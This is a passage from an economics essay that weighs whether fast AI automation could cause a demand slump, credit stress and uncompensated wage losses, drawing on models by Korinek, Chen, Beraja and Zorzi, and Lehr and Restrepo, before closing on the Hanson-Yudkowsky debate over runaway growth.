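Two days after the essay appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which relies largely on standard economics. When a firm sells something, the whole price becomes income for somebody. The firm that cuts $30 million from its payroll pays $15 million of that to AI suppliers and keeps $15 million as profit. The owners of the firm and its suppliers can spend or invest their gains, and either creates sales for someone else.

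Prices also adjust. If competition forces firms to pass on their savings, everyone who still has an income can buy more. If spending still falls, central banks can cut interest rates, which makes it cheaper to borrow to build a factory or buy a house. When people lose their jobs, their tax bills automatically fall and spending on unemployment benefits rises, and legislatures can add further transfers.

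Citadel Securities also doubted that automation would be fast. It argued that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than exists, and that if this demand made computing more expensive than staff, firms would stop replacing people. Job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year earlier, and the share of people who used AI at work every day was stable. The limit on computing is a serious reason to doubt fast automation over the next few years. The figures on jobs and usage show only that the spiral had not begun by February 2026.

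The rebuttal's most quoted point is that output cannot rise while total spending collapses, because national accounts define them to be equal. This is a good answer to the essay's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the accounts but never circulates, but it does not rule out a recession. AI can raise what an economy is able to produce while firms actually produce less because they expect fewer customers. In Citrini Research's story, GDP falls for two quarters by mid-2027, which is consistent with the accounting because output and spending fall together.

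The economist Tyler Cowen and the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong also criticised the essay. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that Armstrong took seriously a comparison with the Engels' pause, when British output grew faster than wages. Robert Allen told him that a new pause began in the early 1970s. The comparison supports the fear that workers will miss out on the gains more than the fear of a slump, because in Allen's account factory owners invested much of their extra profit, so spending continued.

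### How much investment has to rise

Whether total spending falls depends on what owners do with their gains. If automation moves $1 trillion a year from workers, who spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, to owners, who spend 40 cents, their combined spending initially falls by $500 billion a year.

| | Workers | Owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in income | −$1,000 billion | +$1,000 billion | 0 |
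| Change in consumption | −$900 billion | +$400 billion | −$500 billion |

Investment, government spending or exports have to rise by $500 billion a year to keep total spending level. That is about 1.7 percent of GDP in a $30 trillion economy.

If nothing fills the gap, firms sell $500 billion less and pay out less income, so people cut back again. Suppose workers bear 60 percent of these further losses and owners 40 percent. Together they then cut their spending by 70 cents for each dollar lost, and the total fall in output is

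$500 billion / (1 − 0.7) ≈ $1,670 billion

or 5.6 percent of GDP. Lower taxes and higher benefits would cushion households. If they bore only 60 cents of each dollar of lost output, the fall would be about $860 billion, or 2.9 percent, which is still a serious recession.

Citadel Securities claims that a sustained fall in demand would require near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response and hardly any new investment. In the example, far less would be enough to cause an ordinary recession, since $1 trillion is only about 6 percent of American wages. The claim is more plausible for a slump that lasts many years, because investment and policy would have time to respond.

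Speed matters for the same reason. If the $1 trillion moves over two years instead of ten, investment has to grow by an extra $250 billion each year instead of $50 billion. The faster growth is possible, since Citadel Securities put AI investment at about $650 billion, or 2 percent of GDP, in early 2026. But much of this money buys imported chips and equipment, which creates sales in Taiwan or South Korea rather than in the United States.

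The essay's investment figures are also a weak point. A fall of 10 percentage points in labour's share moves $3 trillion in a $30 trillion economy, which leaves a gap of $1.5 trillion in consumption. Yet the large technology companies in Citrini Research's scenario spend $150 to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, or $600 to $800 billion a year, not much more than the whole industry spent in early 2026. That is an oddly small increase when AI is so profitable. The companies might be unable to buy more equipment, and in the story one turbine maker is sold out until 2040. But a shortage of equipment would also limit how many workers AI could replace.

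The same arithmetic raises a problem for Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Scaled to a $30 trillion economy, the scenario adds $9.7 trillion of output, nearly all of which goes to owners. If owners spend 40 cents of each dollar, the other $5.8 trillion would have to be invested. That is about as much as all private investment in the United States today, so investment would have to roughly double. If it didn't, output would be lower than in the model.

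### When the reply fails

Owners' gains from automation are least likely to replace workers' lost spending when owners save them and nobody wants to invest the savings. Buying existing shares only moves the money to another saver. Savings turn into spending only when a firm builds something or a household or government borrows to spend. Falling wages give firms reason to expect fewer customers, and so to build less.

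AI gives firms a lot to build, and in growth models a jump in technology raises the return on new machines. Investment is therefore more likely to fall short when profits come from cutting staff in businesses that need little equipment, or from a dominant position that keeps competitors out. Prices may not fall much in those cases either.

Normally, interest rates fall until enough people want to borrow. But central banks cannot cut far below zero, because savers would hold cash instead. The Federal Reserve reached that limit in December 2008 and stayed there for seven years. It bought bonds to push down long-term rates, but the recovery was still slow. In late 2026, that limit appears to be a more distant worry. The Standard's *ECB flags AI valuations, bond stress and fund losses as main risks* (2026) describes a sharp rise in government bond yields, especially for indebted countries.

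However, high yields make it harder for governments to pay for transfers. The American tax system adds to the difficulty because most federal revenue comes from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls. If income moves from wages to profits, revenue can fall just as more people need help. Citrini Research imagines a scenario in which federal receipts are 12 percent below forecast in early 2028.

Policy can also come too late. Changes in interest rates take a year or more to take full effect, and new programmes need legislation. Congress passed a huge relief bill within weeks in March 2020, but closed restaurants made the need for it obvious. Displacement by AI may begin with firms not advertising jobs they would otherwise have filled, which nobody counts as job losses. Many displaced workers could exhaust their unemployment benefits before Congress agreed that there was a problem.

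Debts fixed in dollars weaken the argument about falling prices. Suppose a household earns $100,000 and pays $30,000 a year on its mortgage, and then wages and prices both fall 10 percent. Its $90,000 income buys as much as before, but the mortgage payment is still $30,000. The remaining $60,000 buys what $66,700 used to buy, nearly 5 percent less than the $70,000 the household had left before. The lender gains, but lenders usually spend less of an extra dollar than borrowers do. If the household defaults, the lender may lose too.

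### Chen's model of the spiral

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, tried to find the point at which such a spiral becomes explosive. The paper, which came out in March, is a preprint by a single author, Xupeng Chen of New York University's electrical and computer engineering department. Its demand equation is

C = c × s × Y + (1 − c) × (1 − s) × Y

where C is consumption, Y is output, s is labour's share of income and c is the fraction of each dollar of wages that people spend. With c at 0.85, workers spend 85 cents and owners 15. A fall in labour's share from 56 to 46 percent then cuts consumption by 7 percent of GDP.

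The equation forces the two fractions to add up to 1, which exaggerates the effect. Chen acknowledges this, citing evidence that owners spend 30 to 40 cents of each dollar. At 35 cents, consumption falls by 5 percent of GDP.

A second equation describes how labour's share changes each year:

change in s = −d × f − β × π + ρ

f is the pace at which AI can take over work, and d is the fraction of automatable tasks that firms have automated. π is the percentage by which sales fall short of what firms expected, and β measures how strongly firms respond to the shortfall by replacing more staff. ρ is the rate at which new tasks for people appear.

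Chen describes three regimes:

- New tasks appear faster than AI removes old ones, and labour's share does not fall.
- AI removes tasks faster, but labour's share settles at a lower level.
- AI improves faster than a critical rate, and labour's share collapses to zero unless governments intervene.

How fast labour's share of income falls depends largely on how quickly businesses adopt AI and how quickly new tasks appear. In the model's main version, adoption follows an S-curve, rising from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling in about 2.2 years, far faster than AI has spread among American businesses in the Census survey. New tasks respond slowly because the part of their growth that depends on AI doubles only when AI capability quadruples.

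The critical rate does not follow from the equations. Suppose labour's share falls by 1 percentage point while output, investment, government spending and firms' expectations stay fixed. Consumption falls by 0.7 percent of GDP, so sales are 0.7 percent below what firms expected. With the paper's β of 0.3, labour's share then falls by an extra 0.21 points a year. The decline therefore reinforces itself however fast or slowly AI improves. In Chen's proof, the term for this feedback has the opposite sign, so lost demand appears to steady the economy. If firms forecast their sales correctly, π is zero and the feedback disappears, again at any speed of AI progress.

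The published threshold also conflicts with the simulations. With the paper's numbers, the formula gives a critical rate of about 44 percent a year, and new tasks raise it. Yet Chen presents a run at 40 percent as an example of explosive displacement.

With the sign corrected, the feedback is unstable but slow. An initial drop grows by about 21 percent a year and takes more than three years to double, which should give a central bank time to respond. That result depends on the value of β, for which there is little evidence. The calculation also ignores that once workers accept lower pay, replacing them saves less, which would slow the feedback.

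In 2,000 simulations with varying assumptions, Chen found that the median outcome was benign, but about 14 percent produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30 percent. That 14 percent depends on the ranges Chen chose for the assumptions and on the equations used in every simulation, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

### Loans made against salaries

Credit could make even a slow spiral dangerous, because lenders may cut back long before demand falls far. Chen illustrates the risk with a formula in which default becomes likely as a borrower's income falls toward the required debt payments. The paper's example borrower spends two thirds of income on debt, far more than most mortgage lenders allow. The last column applies the formula to a borrower who spends 43 percent, a common upper limit in the United States.

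| Fall in income | Yearly chance of default, debt payments at 67 percent of income | Yearly chance of default, debt payments at 43 percent of income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 percent | Almost zero |
| 20 percent | 18 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 30 percent | 40 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 50 percent | 92 percent | 23 percent |

Real households would get into trouble sooner than the last column suggests, since they also have to buy food. But a moderate pay cut for all office workers would probably still do little damage to mortgages, while a smaller number of people losing most of their income, like the product manager in Citrini Research's story who loses 75 percent of hers, could do a lot.

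A lender may lose little on a default because it can sell the house. In the essay, borrowers made 20 percent down payments and San Francisco prices have fallen 11 percent by June 2028, so most lenders could still recover their money. Losses would spread if prices fell much further. Chen adds that a national mortgage crisis would require lasting income losses among many similar borrowers who couldn't refinance. When Houston's oil industry collapsed in the 1980s, house prices there fell about 30 percent, but there was no national crash. Office workers live in every large city, so the damage from AI might be more widespread.

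### An investment boom and its risks

So far, AI has created a lot of demand. Companies are building data centres faster than they are cutting payrolls, and the immediate risk is that they borrow too much. Their borrowing could push up interest rates for everyone else, including families seeking mortgages, because they would all be competing for the same savings. Under the Ramsey rule, expectations of fast growth could also raise rates. In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England called the pace of AI investment historically unprecedented but found little evidence that it was making it harder for other businesses or governments to borrow.

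Borrowing has since grown. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimated in November that AI-related bonds from the largest technology companies would more than double this year to over $305 billion, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank judged that the boom was supporting world growth but also making the financial system more fragile.

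Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) found most of these companies now spend more on AI infrastructure than their operations bring in. By mid-2026 they had more than $4 trillion of commitments that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. Many of their debts will outlast the chips they paid for. If a company borrows for ten years to buy chips that are obsolete after five, it has to buy new ones while still paying for the old. The ECB compared the rapid move to debt with the dot-com and American housing bubbles, though it did not call AI a bubble.

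The Bank of England said in July that investments in AI will pay off only if many firms adopt it profitably, the infrastructure gets built and finance stays easy to obtain. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports the Bank's warning that heavy borrowing by investors could amplify any fall in share prices. The Bank estimated that a sharp fall could reduce British GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). By early November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq was nearly 8 percent below its peak, a modest fall compared with the sharp one the Bank considered.

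Both central banks expect ordinary banks to cope. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports the ECB's view that euro-area banks have enough capital and cash to absorb losses, but that safeguards are weaker at investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system. Citrini Research set its imaginary crisis among these funds and lenders too. Its scenario begins with AI succeeding, whereas the central banks worry mainly that AI will earn less than investors expect.

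AI could succeed and still disappoint its investors. The ECB lists competition from cheaper AI models as one threat to AI companies' earnings. Cheaper models would let other firms replace staff faster, but they would also make it harder for companies that built expensive data centres to repay their debts. Investment would then fall just when more was needed to make up for lost wages.

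## Whether a larger economy leaves everyone better off

The fifth premise of the reassuring argument is that the gains from a new technology exceed the losses and eventually reach nearly everyone. These are two separate claims, because output can rise while most people's incomes fall.

### Two ways to judge a gain

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if at least one person gains and nobody loses. Few real changes pass this test, so economists often use a weaker one, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough to fully compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

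Suppose an economy consists of a bookkeeper, a clerk and the owner of the firm that employs them. The firm buys an AI system, and output rises by a fifth.

| Yearly income | Before AI | After AI | After AI and a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | $50,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| Clerk | $50,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Owner | $100,000 | $165,000 | $140,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |

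The change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the owner gains $65,000 and the other two people lose a total of $25,000. But two of the three are poorer, and the change becomes a Pareto improvement only if the owner actually compensates them for their losses.

The Kaldor-Hicks test also treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. If people care about the percentage change in their income, we can compare the two situations by multiplying the three incomes. In thousands of dollars, the product is 250,000 before AI and 231,000 after it, so by this measure the richer economy is worse until the owner compensates the other two people.

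Hicks replied to this problem in 1941. He argued that if a country keeps making changes that pass the test, almost everyone should eventually be better off, because the people who lose from one change gain from many others. Suppose each of ten inventions cuts the incomes of a random 5 percent of workers by a fifth and raises everyone else's by 3 percent. After all ten, about 91 percent of workers are better off. This is probably the best theoretical case for the fifth premise, and it fits a century in which the tractor, the dial telephone and the spreadsheet each displaced different people.

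The reply works much less well for one very large change. If a single invention cuts the incomes of half the workforce by a fifth, those workers have to wait for later inventions to make up the loss. They gain as customers from anything that AI makes cheaper, but even free tax returns and legal advice would not replace the income they need for rent.

### Why compensation does not happen by itself

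According to the second welfare theorem, a government can reach any efficient outcome by moving money between people and then leaving markets alone. If this held in practice, the government would have no reason to slow a useful technology, because it could compensate anyone the technology hurt.

The theorem requires that people can buy insurance against every risk, and nobody can buy insurance against their occupation disappearing. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that software will eliminate the jobs of all 200,000 tax preparers in the first section's example, and that each would then lose $15,000 a year for 20 years. A fair premium would be $3,000 a year. But when the software arrived, every preparer would claim at once, and the insurer would owe $60 billion after collecting only $600 million a year in premiums. It could spread the risk by covering many unrelated occupations,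 but AI threatens a lot of office occupations at the same time.

Workers could also protect themselves by owning shares in the firms that gain, but the wealthiest 10 percent of American households hold almost all company shares (Beraja and Zorzi 2024, *Inefficient Automation*). A modest portfolio would not offset the losses in the extreme scenario for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues, where knowledge workers' total pay is 31 percent lower than it would be without AI and each dollar of existing capital earns about 28 percent more. A household with average losses would need to get more than half its income from investments to break even.

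The theorem also assumes that transfers cost nothing beyond the money itself. That would require payments that nobody can qualify for by changing their behaviour. Lehr and Restrepo (2024) point out in *Optimal Gradualism* that it may be costly to distinguish people whose work has been disrupted by technology from those who lost their jobs through ordinary turnover. If the government pays everyone who leaves bookkeeping, some bookkeepers will leave to get the payment, and if it pays everyone with a low income, some people will work less.

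These problems exist at any speed, but in a slow transition people can partly insure themselves by saving, retraining or retiring on schedule. In a fast one, they have a much greater need for insurance, which they couldn't buy, and for transfers, which may not come.

### How automation moves wages

Automation reduces demand for workers in the tasks machines take over, but it also lowers production costs, which raises demand for the work people still do. Scarce capital then limits how much of the gain reaches workers.

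In Korinek and colleagues' model, these forces reduce to a simple approximation:

change in average wage ≈ productivity gain − ⅔ × rise in the price of capital

The price of capital is the cost of renting a machine for a year, and the productivity gain is averaged over all the work that people did before AI. The ⅔ is capital's share of income divided by labour's, or 40/60. In the substantial scenario, productivity rises by about 5.4 percent and the price of capital by 4.6 percent, so the formula gives a wage rise of about 2.3 percent, compared with the exact figure of 1.9 percent. If the price of capital had not changed, wages would have risen by as much as productivity.

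In this model, the number of tasks that people lose affects wages only because machines need capital to do those tasks, which pushes up capital's price. The worst technology for wages is therefore one that replaces many people but saves little money. Suppose AI replaces a worker in 90 percent of its uses and creates no new tasks for people. If it cuts the cost of a task by 20 percent, the model's approximation implies that average wages rise only if the supply of capital grows by at least 5.8 percent for every 1 percent increase in its price. If AI halves the cost, 1.2 percent is enough. Korinek and colleagues assume 3 percent, so in their model average wages would fall if AI cut the cost by 20 percent and rise if it halved the cost.

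Workers keep more of the gain once firms have had time to add capital. Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning showed in 2019 that new technology cannot lower the average wage if firms can get as much capital as they want at an unchanged price. A firm could ignore the technology, rent the same equipment as before and still afford to pay the old wage, so competition for workers keeps the average from falling below it.

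This result supports the fifth premise, but it applies only to the average wage, so bookkeepers can lose while electricians gain. It also depends on capital's price returning to its old level, which may never happen if machines can do nearly everything.

### When automation outruns capital

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) explains why past growth reached workers. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and labour was plentiful, so wages stayed near subsistence. Afterwards, firms could build more machines but not more workers, so labour became the scarce input and wages rose about twentyfold along with output. If AI and robots can do any human work, labour is no longer scarce, and wages need not rise with output.

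A small model shows how wages can rise for a long time before this happens. Suppose production needs many tasks, each of which takes an equal share of spending (σ = 1). A machine does as much of an automated task as a worker would. Without machines, each worker produces and earns 1. If there are k machines per worker and machines can do a share s of all tasks, the wage is

w = (k × (1 − s)/s)^s

as long as machines are plentiful enough for firms to use them in every task they can do.

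| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker, 10 machines each | Wage, 10 machines each | Wage, 100 machines each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 3.1 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 50 percent | 6.3 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| 75 percent | 9.9 | 2.5 | 13.9 |
| 90 percent | 11.0 | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| All | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With 10 machines per worker, wages peak when machines can do about half the tasks, then fall while output keeps rising. If the share of tasks machines can do rises from 50 to 90 percent as the number of machines grows tenfold, the wage rises from 3.2 to 8.7. If the same automation happens before anyone can build the additional machines, the wage drops to 1.1. Once machines can do every task, a worker earns only what a machine earns, however many machines there are.

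Korinek and Donghyun Suh model this race between automation and capital more fully in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Wages can keep rising indefinitely if automation is slow enough. They collapse if machines become able to do every task, and can start to fall before then if automation outpaces the growth of capital. Korinek's research summary for the NBER, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, compares three of their scenarios. In the first, automation continues at its past pace and wages grow steadily. In the other two, AI matches people at all work, after 20 years in one and 5 in the other, and output grows more than tenfold while wages collapse.

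The price of capital explains why this result differs from Caselli and Manning's. Under full automation, returns to extra machines no longer diminish, so capital can remain expensive forever and wages need not recover. The result requires robots as well as software. It also leaves out general progress that raises the productivity of people and machines equally, which would raise the final wage.

### Worker-replacing progress

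Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz asked in 2018 whether progress that replaces workers could still make some people better off without making anyone worse off (a Pareto improvement). They separate two sources of inequality. First, inventors and their companies profit from the new technology. Second, changes in wages and other prices move income between people who had nothing to do with it. For example, someone who happens to own land near a data centre may become rich.

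Windfalls like this make it easier to compensate the losers, because governments can tax them without discouraging production. The landowner can't respond by supplying less land. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that under plausible conditions governments could compensate the losers without damaging incentives, even if machines come to dominate human labour. Ordinary profits are harder to tax without such damage because they include the return on building machines, and people may build fewer if that return is taxed.

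They also consider steering technology towards tools that raise demand for workers, such as assistants that make an employee more productive. They regard this as second best, useful where transfers are too costly or don't happen. Noah Smith's objection that nobody can tell in advance which tools will raise demand for workers applies here too.

Compensating losers is harder across borders, and "everyone" in the fifth premise usually means everyone in the countries that own the technology. If American companies replace a call centre in Manila with AI, their customers and shareholders gain, but the people who lose their jobs live in the Philippines. According to NBER's summary, Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that governments can in principle compensate losers at home, but no effective mechanism exists for compensating a whole country whose exports lose value.

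### What compensation would cost

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in their extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP a year would keep knowledge workers' income where it would have been without AI. That is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent ahead, so the scenario easily passes the Kaldor-Hicks test.

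If GDP would have been $30 trillion without AI, the transfer comes to about $3.6 trillion, or $36,000 a year for each of roughly 99 million knowledge workers. American unemployment benefits cost about 0.1 percent of GDP in an ordinary year, so the transfer would be around 90 times as large. The closest model was Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for retraining and income support for workers displaced by imports. It cost well under $1 billion a year, and Congress let it lapse in 2022. Korinek and colleagues note that transfers this large have no precedent as a response to technological change.

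Compensation takes a larger share of the economic gain when the technology is less capable. In the version that combines the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption and scarce capital, GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but compensating knowledge workers would take 84 percent of the gain. If taxes and transfers cost another 20 cents for each dollar paid out, compensation would use up the entire gain. In the extreme scenario, the gain is almost three times the loss, so some of it could remain even if the transfer system were very wasteful.

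### Whether tax revenue would keep up

Faster growth should make such transfers easier to afford, since a larger economy pays more tax. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, tested this for the 27 countries of the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for most health care and education. As shares of the economy, the budget in their model is

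deficit = public services − labour tax − capital tax − consumption tax − everything else

Automation moves income from labour to capital, which is taxed more lightly, so tax revenue grows more slowly than output. Public services also become relatively more expensive, because they employ a lot of people and wages rise. In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services, cutting the cost of each of these tasks by 20 percent. Output grows by 12 percent, but the deficit rises by nearly 1 percent of output if people get the extra public services they want as they become richer. Almost all of the rise in the deficit comes from the shift to more lightly taxed income.

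The result depends heavily on government spending. People would want 11.3 percent more public services, but the existing tax system could fund only 7.3 percent more without increasing the deficit. If governments freeze services at today's level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 percent of output. But if foreign investors own the additional capital, the deficit rises even with a freeze, because much of the new income leaves the country.

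Bastani and colleagues leave out any rise in unemployment and assume that cash benefits grow in line with GDP. Benefits that track wages or prices would grow more slowly and could cancel the whole increase in the deficit, but only because recipients would fall further behind everyone else.

For a rough estimate of the extreme American scenario, suppose the government takes 35 percent of labour income and 20 percent of capital income (invented rates). Labour's share falls from 60 to 45 percent, so revenue falls from 29 to 27 percent of GDP. Because GDP is almost a third larger, revenue still rises by about $1.9 trillion. Full compensation costs $3.6 trillion. Even if the government spent all the extra revenue on compensation, with no increase for schools or hospitals, it would be $1.6 trillion short. Raising the tax on capital income from 20 to nearly 28 percent would close the gap if owners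 did not change their behaviour.

So the money would exist, and the required tax rate is not extraordinary. But higher taxes on capital may lead owners to build fewer machines, and wages during a fast transition depend on building them quickly. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (Atolia, Holland and Kreamer) finds that if workers could vote on the matter, it would be best in the long run to tax capital more than labour and use the money for a partial basic income. That finding applies to the years after capital has adjusted, by which time many displaced workers would have spent their savings.

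### Whether firms automate too fast

If compensation is unlikely, a government might slow automation instead. Several recent models contradict the view most economists start from, that firms automate at roughly the right speed because they bear the costs of new machines and earn the profits.

Beraja and Zorzi's argument depends on some workers being unable to borrow. Suppose automation costs a bookkeeper $100 of income today but adds $150 to her pay in ten years, when she has found better work. At an interest rate of 3 percent, $100 today is worth $134 in ten years, so she gains if she can borrow at that rate to cover the loss. If no bank will lend to her and she is behind on the rent, she might need $200 later to make up for losing $100 now. Firms use the market interest rate to decide how much to automate, so they treat the change as good for her when it isn't. Automation is then faster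 than is efficient, even if we place no value on equality.

Their model of the American economy includes unemployment benefits and progressive taxes. Without intervention, half of the eventual automation happens within 16 years, and the best policy stretches this to 22. Under that policy, the government taxes investment in automation at about 5 percent at first, raises the rate to 7 percent over a decade and lowers it to almost zero by year 25. The overall gain is equivalent to a 0.2 percent increase in consumption. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.8 percent, but other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent, so this version does not leave everyone better off.

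The size of that gain is uncertain. A 2022 working paper by Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4 percent, twenty times the published estimate. In the published model, wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average displaced worker to help as much as the tax, or $200 billion for every 10 million displaced workers.

Lehr and Restrepo arrive at a similar policy out of concern for fairness. In their model, workers who start out identical gain or lose depending on whose jobs the technology affects. They fitted the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States after 1985, and estimate that 2.7 percent of affected workers moved to other kinds of work each year. At that rate, it takes about 26 years for half of them to leave. In the fitted model, the best tax on automation is 7.5 to 10 percent for the first decade and declines after that. It would have turned the affected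 workers' lifetime loss of 1 to 3 percent into a gain of up to 1 percent.

A small tax on automation can help workers at little cost because it stops only the least useful automation. Suppose a machine can do $100 worth of a clerk's work for $97. A 5 percent tax raises the cost to about $102, so the firm keeps the clerk and the country gives up a saving of $3. If the machine costs $60, the firm still buys it. Slower invention would take away the $60 machine too. Lehr and Restrepo find no benefit from slower technical progress in the cases they studied, even when governments don't tax automation. Their argument supports delaying some uses of a technology, but not holding back research.

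The same logic limits what such taxes could do about AI. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, people who stay in an automated job earn what the machine costs, including the tax. If an AI agent does a $60,000 job for $6,000, a 10 percent tax raises its cost to $6,600. Hardly any firm would change its plans, and an employee who stayed would earn only $600 more than without the tax. The tax would have to be 900 percent to raise the agent's cost to $60,000. Modest taxes can therefore slow automation when machines are slightly cheaper than people, but for very cheap AI they would mainly raise revenue.

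In the model in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022), young people can choose which skills to acquire, but current routine workers can no longer move to other occupations. The best policy therefore taxes robots while those workers are active and stops when they have retired. The paper also finds that combining robot taxes with a more progressive version of the current American income tax reduces inequality but makes the economy substantially less efficient. A completely redesigned income tax could reduce inequality with a smaller loss of efficiency.

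In *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), the best pace of automation also depends on the age of displaced workers. In this model, displaced workers queue for retraining, older workers complete it less often, and some give up and leave the labour force. At the best pace, automation rises from 10 to 90 percent of its final level in about 13 years when 75 percent of displaced workers are young, and in about 18 years when only 35 percent are. Faster adoption adds disproportionately to the number of older people who never work again. The model also implies that retraining capacity is worth more in an ageing country, though rising pension and health costs leave such countries less money for it.

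### Objections to slowing down

Delay also postpones the gains. If the whole extreme scenario arrived one year later, output in 2030 would be about 13 percent lower, a loss of $5 trillion in the example economy. That is more than the $3.6 trillion needed to compensate knowledge workers in full that year, and the delay would only reduce their losses. For a technology this productive, transfers are much better value than a general delay. Taxes like Beraja and Zorzi's cost far less than such a delay because they postpone only the automation that saves little. But transfers help only if governments pay them, and governments have rarely compensated displaced workers in full.

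Foreign competition weakens any policy to slow AI adoption that one country adopts alone. If the United States taxed AI bookkeeping and Ireland did not, American firms could buy the service from Ireland, and American bookkeepers would still lose their jobs. A government could also tax AI services bought from abroad, much as many countries charge sales tax on imports. That would protect bookkeepers who work for local customers, but an American factory that exports its goods would pay more for bookkeeping than its foreign rivals and still have to match their prices. The argument for slowing down is therefore strongest for local services and for policies that countries adopt together.

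A temporary policy may also become permanent, because the people it protects vote and lobby. In 1961, rich countries agreed on short-term limits on cotton textile imports to give their own mills time to adjust. Governments renewed and extended the limits until 2005, and customers paid more for clothes throughout. Protection can also persuade workers to stay in a shrinking occupation when they would be better off leaving early. Lehr and Restrepo allow for this effect, which is a reason to phase out the tax faster. But even on their fastest schedule for routine jobs, the tax would still have been 1 percent in 2020, 35 years after it began, giving an industry ample time to organise to keep it.

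## What happens if the fast-growing part outgrows the rest

Taxes on automation and payments to displaced workers both require a government that can still collect money and enforce its rules. That ability is easiest to take for granted while the changing part of the economy is small. The reassuring argument depends on the unstated assumption that this part will stay small, which fast enough growth could make false within a few years.

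### How a small sector overtakes the rest

Suppose a sector produces 0.1 percent of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 percent a year.

| Year | Sector's share of output | Growth of total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 percent | 2.1 percent |
| 5 | 2.8 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 7 | 10 percent | 12 percent |
| 10 | 46 percent | 47 percent |
| 12 | 76 percent | 77 percent |

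The sector takes seven years to reach a tenth of the economy, then only 3.3 more to reach half. The time from a tenth to half is ln 9 divided by the difference between the logarithmic growth rates of the sector and the rest of the economy, or 2.197 / 0.673. If the sector doubled every month, it would go from 0.1 percent to half in 10 months, and from a tenth to half in 3.2 months. A legislature that first noticed the sector at a tenth of the economy would have less than one presidential term to act before it reached half if it doubled yearly, and about one summer if it doubled monthly.

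Industries rarely grow like this for long, because they run out of customers or materials. The table also assumes that the sector's prices hold up. Whether they do depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between its product and everything else:

| σ | Share of spending after 10 years | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 percent | Never |
| 1 | 0.1 percent | Never |
| 2 | 2.8 percent | 21 years |
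| 5 | 18 percent | 13 years |
| Perfect substitutes | 46 percent | 10 years |

Tax returns are a poor substitute for other goods, so their elasticity of substitution (σ) is low. AI that could do almost any job would have a high σ, because employers could use it in place of nearly anyone.

But a sector with a small share of spending can still be powerful. With σ at 0.5, the sector produces about 1,000 times as much after ten years as it did at the start, and customers pay almost nothing for it. This is harmless if the product is legal advice, but if it is software for breaking into banks, the market price is a poor guide to what its owner could do with it.

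### Whether one project could outrun the world

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long expected machines to transform the economy, but he doubts that a single project could leave everyone else behind. In *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions* (Hanson, 2006), he wrote that intelligent machines could bring very rapid growth and rapidly falling human wages. He pointed out that each earlier jump in growth took less time than the economy had previously needed to double, which suggested that the next would take less than 15 years.

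Hanson argued about this in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thinks that a machine able to improve itself could go from unimpressive to unstoppable very quickly. Their blog posts became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for such a leap. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements secret and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan could work.

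The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team had publicly demonstrated a mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team, because good tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

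Hanson also listed conditions that affect the size of the winner's lead in a technological race. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins make later wins easier. It shrinks when competitors copy each other, share standards or need each other's products. Farming and industry spread easily by imitation, so he expects AI to spread that way too.

He is asking his opponents to explain very fast growth. A project with a millionth of world output, a little over $100 million a year, has to double about 20 times relative to everyone else to match their output. Doing that in four weeks would mean doubling every 34 hours, while the rest of the world was also trying to improve its software.

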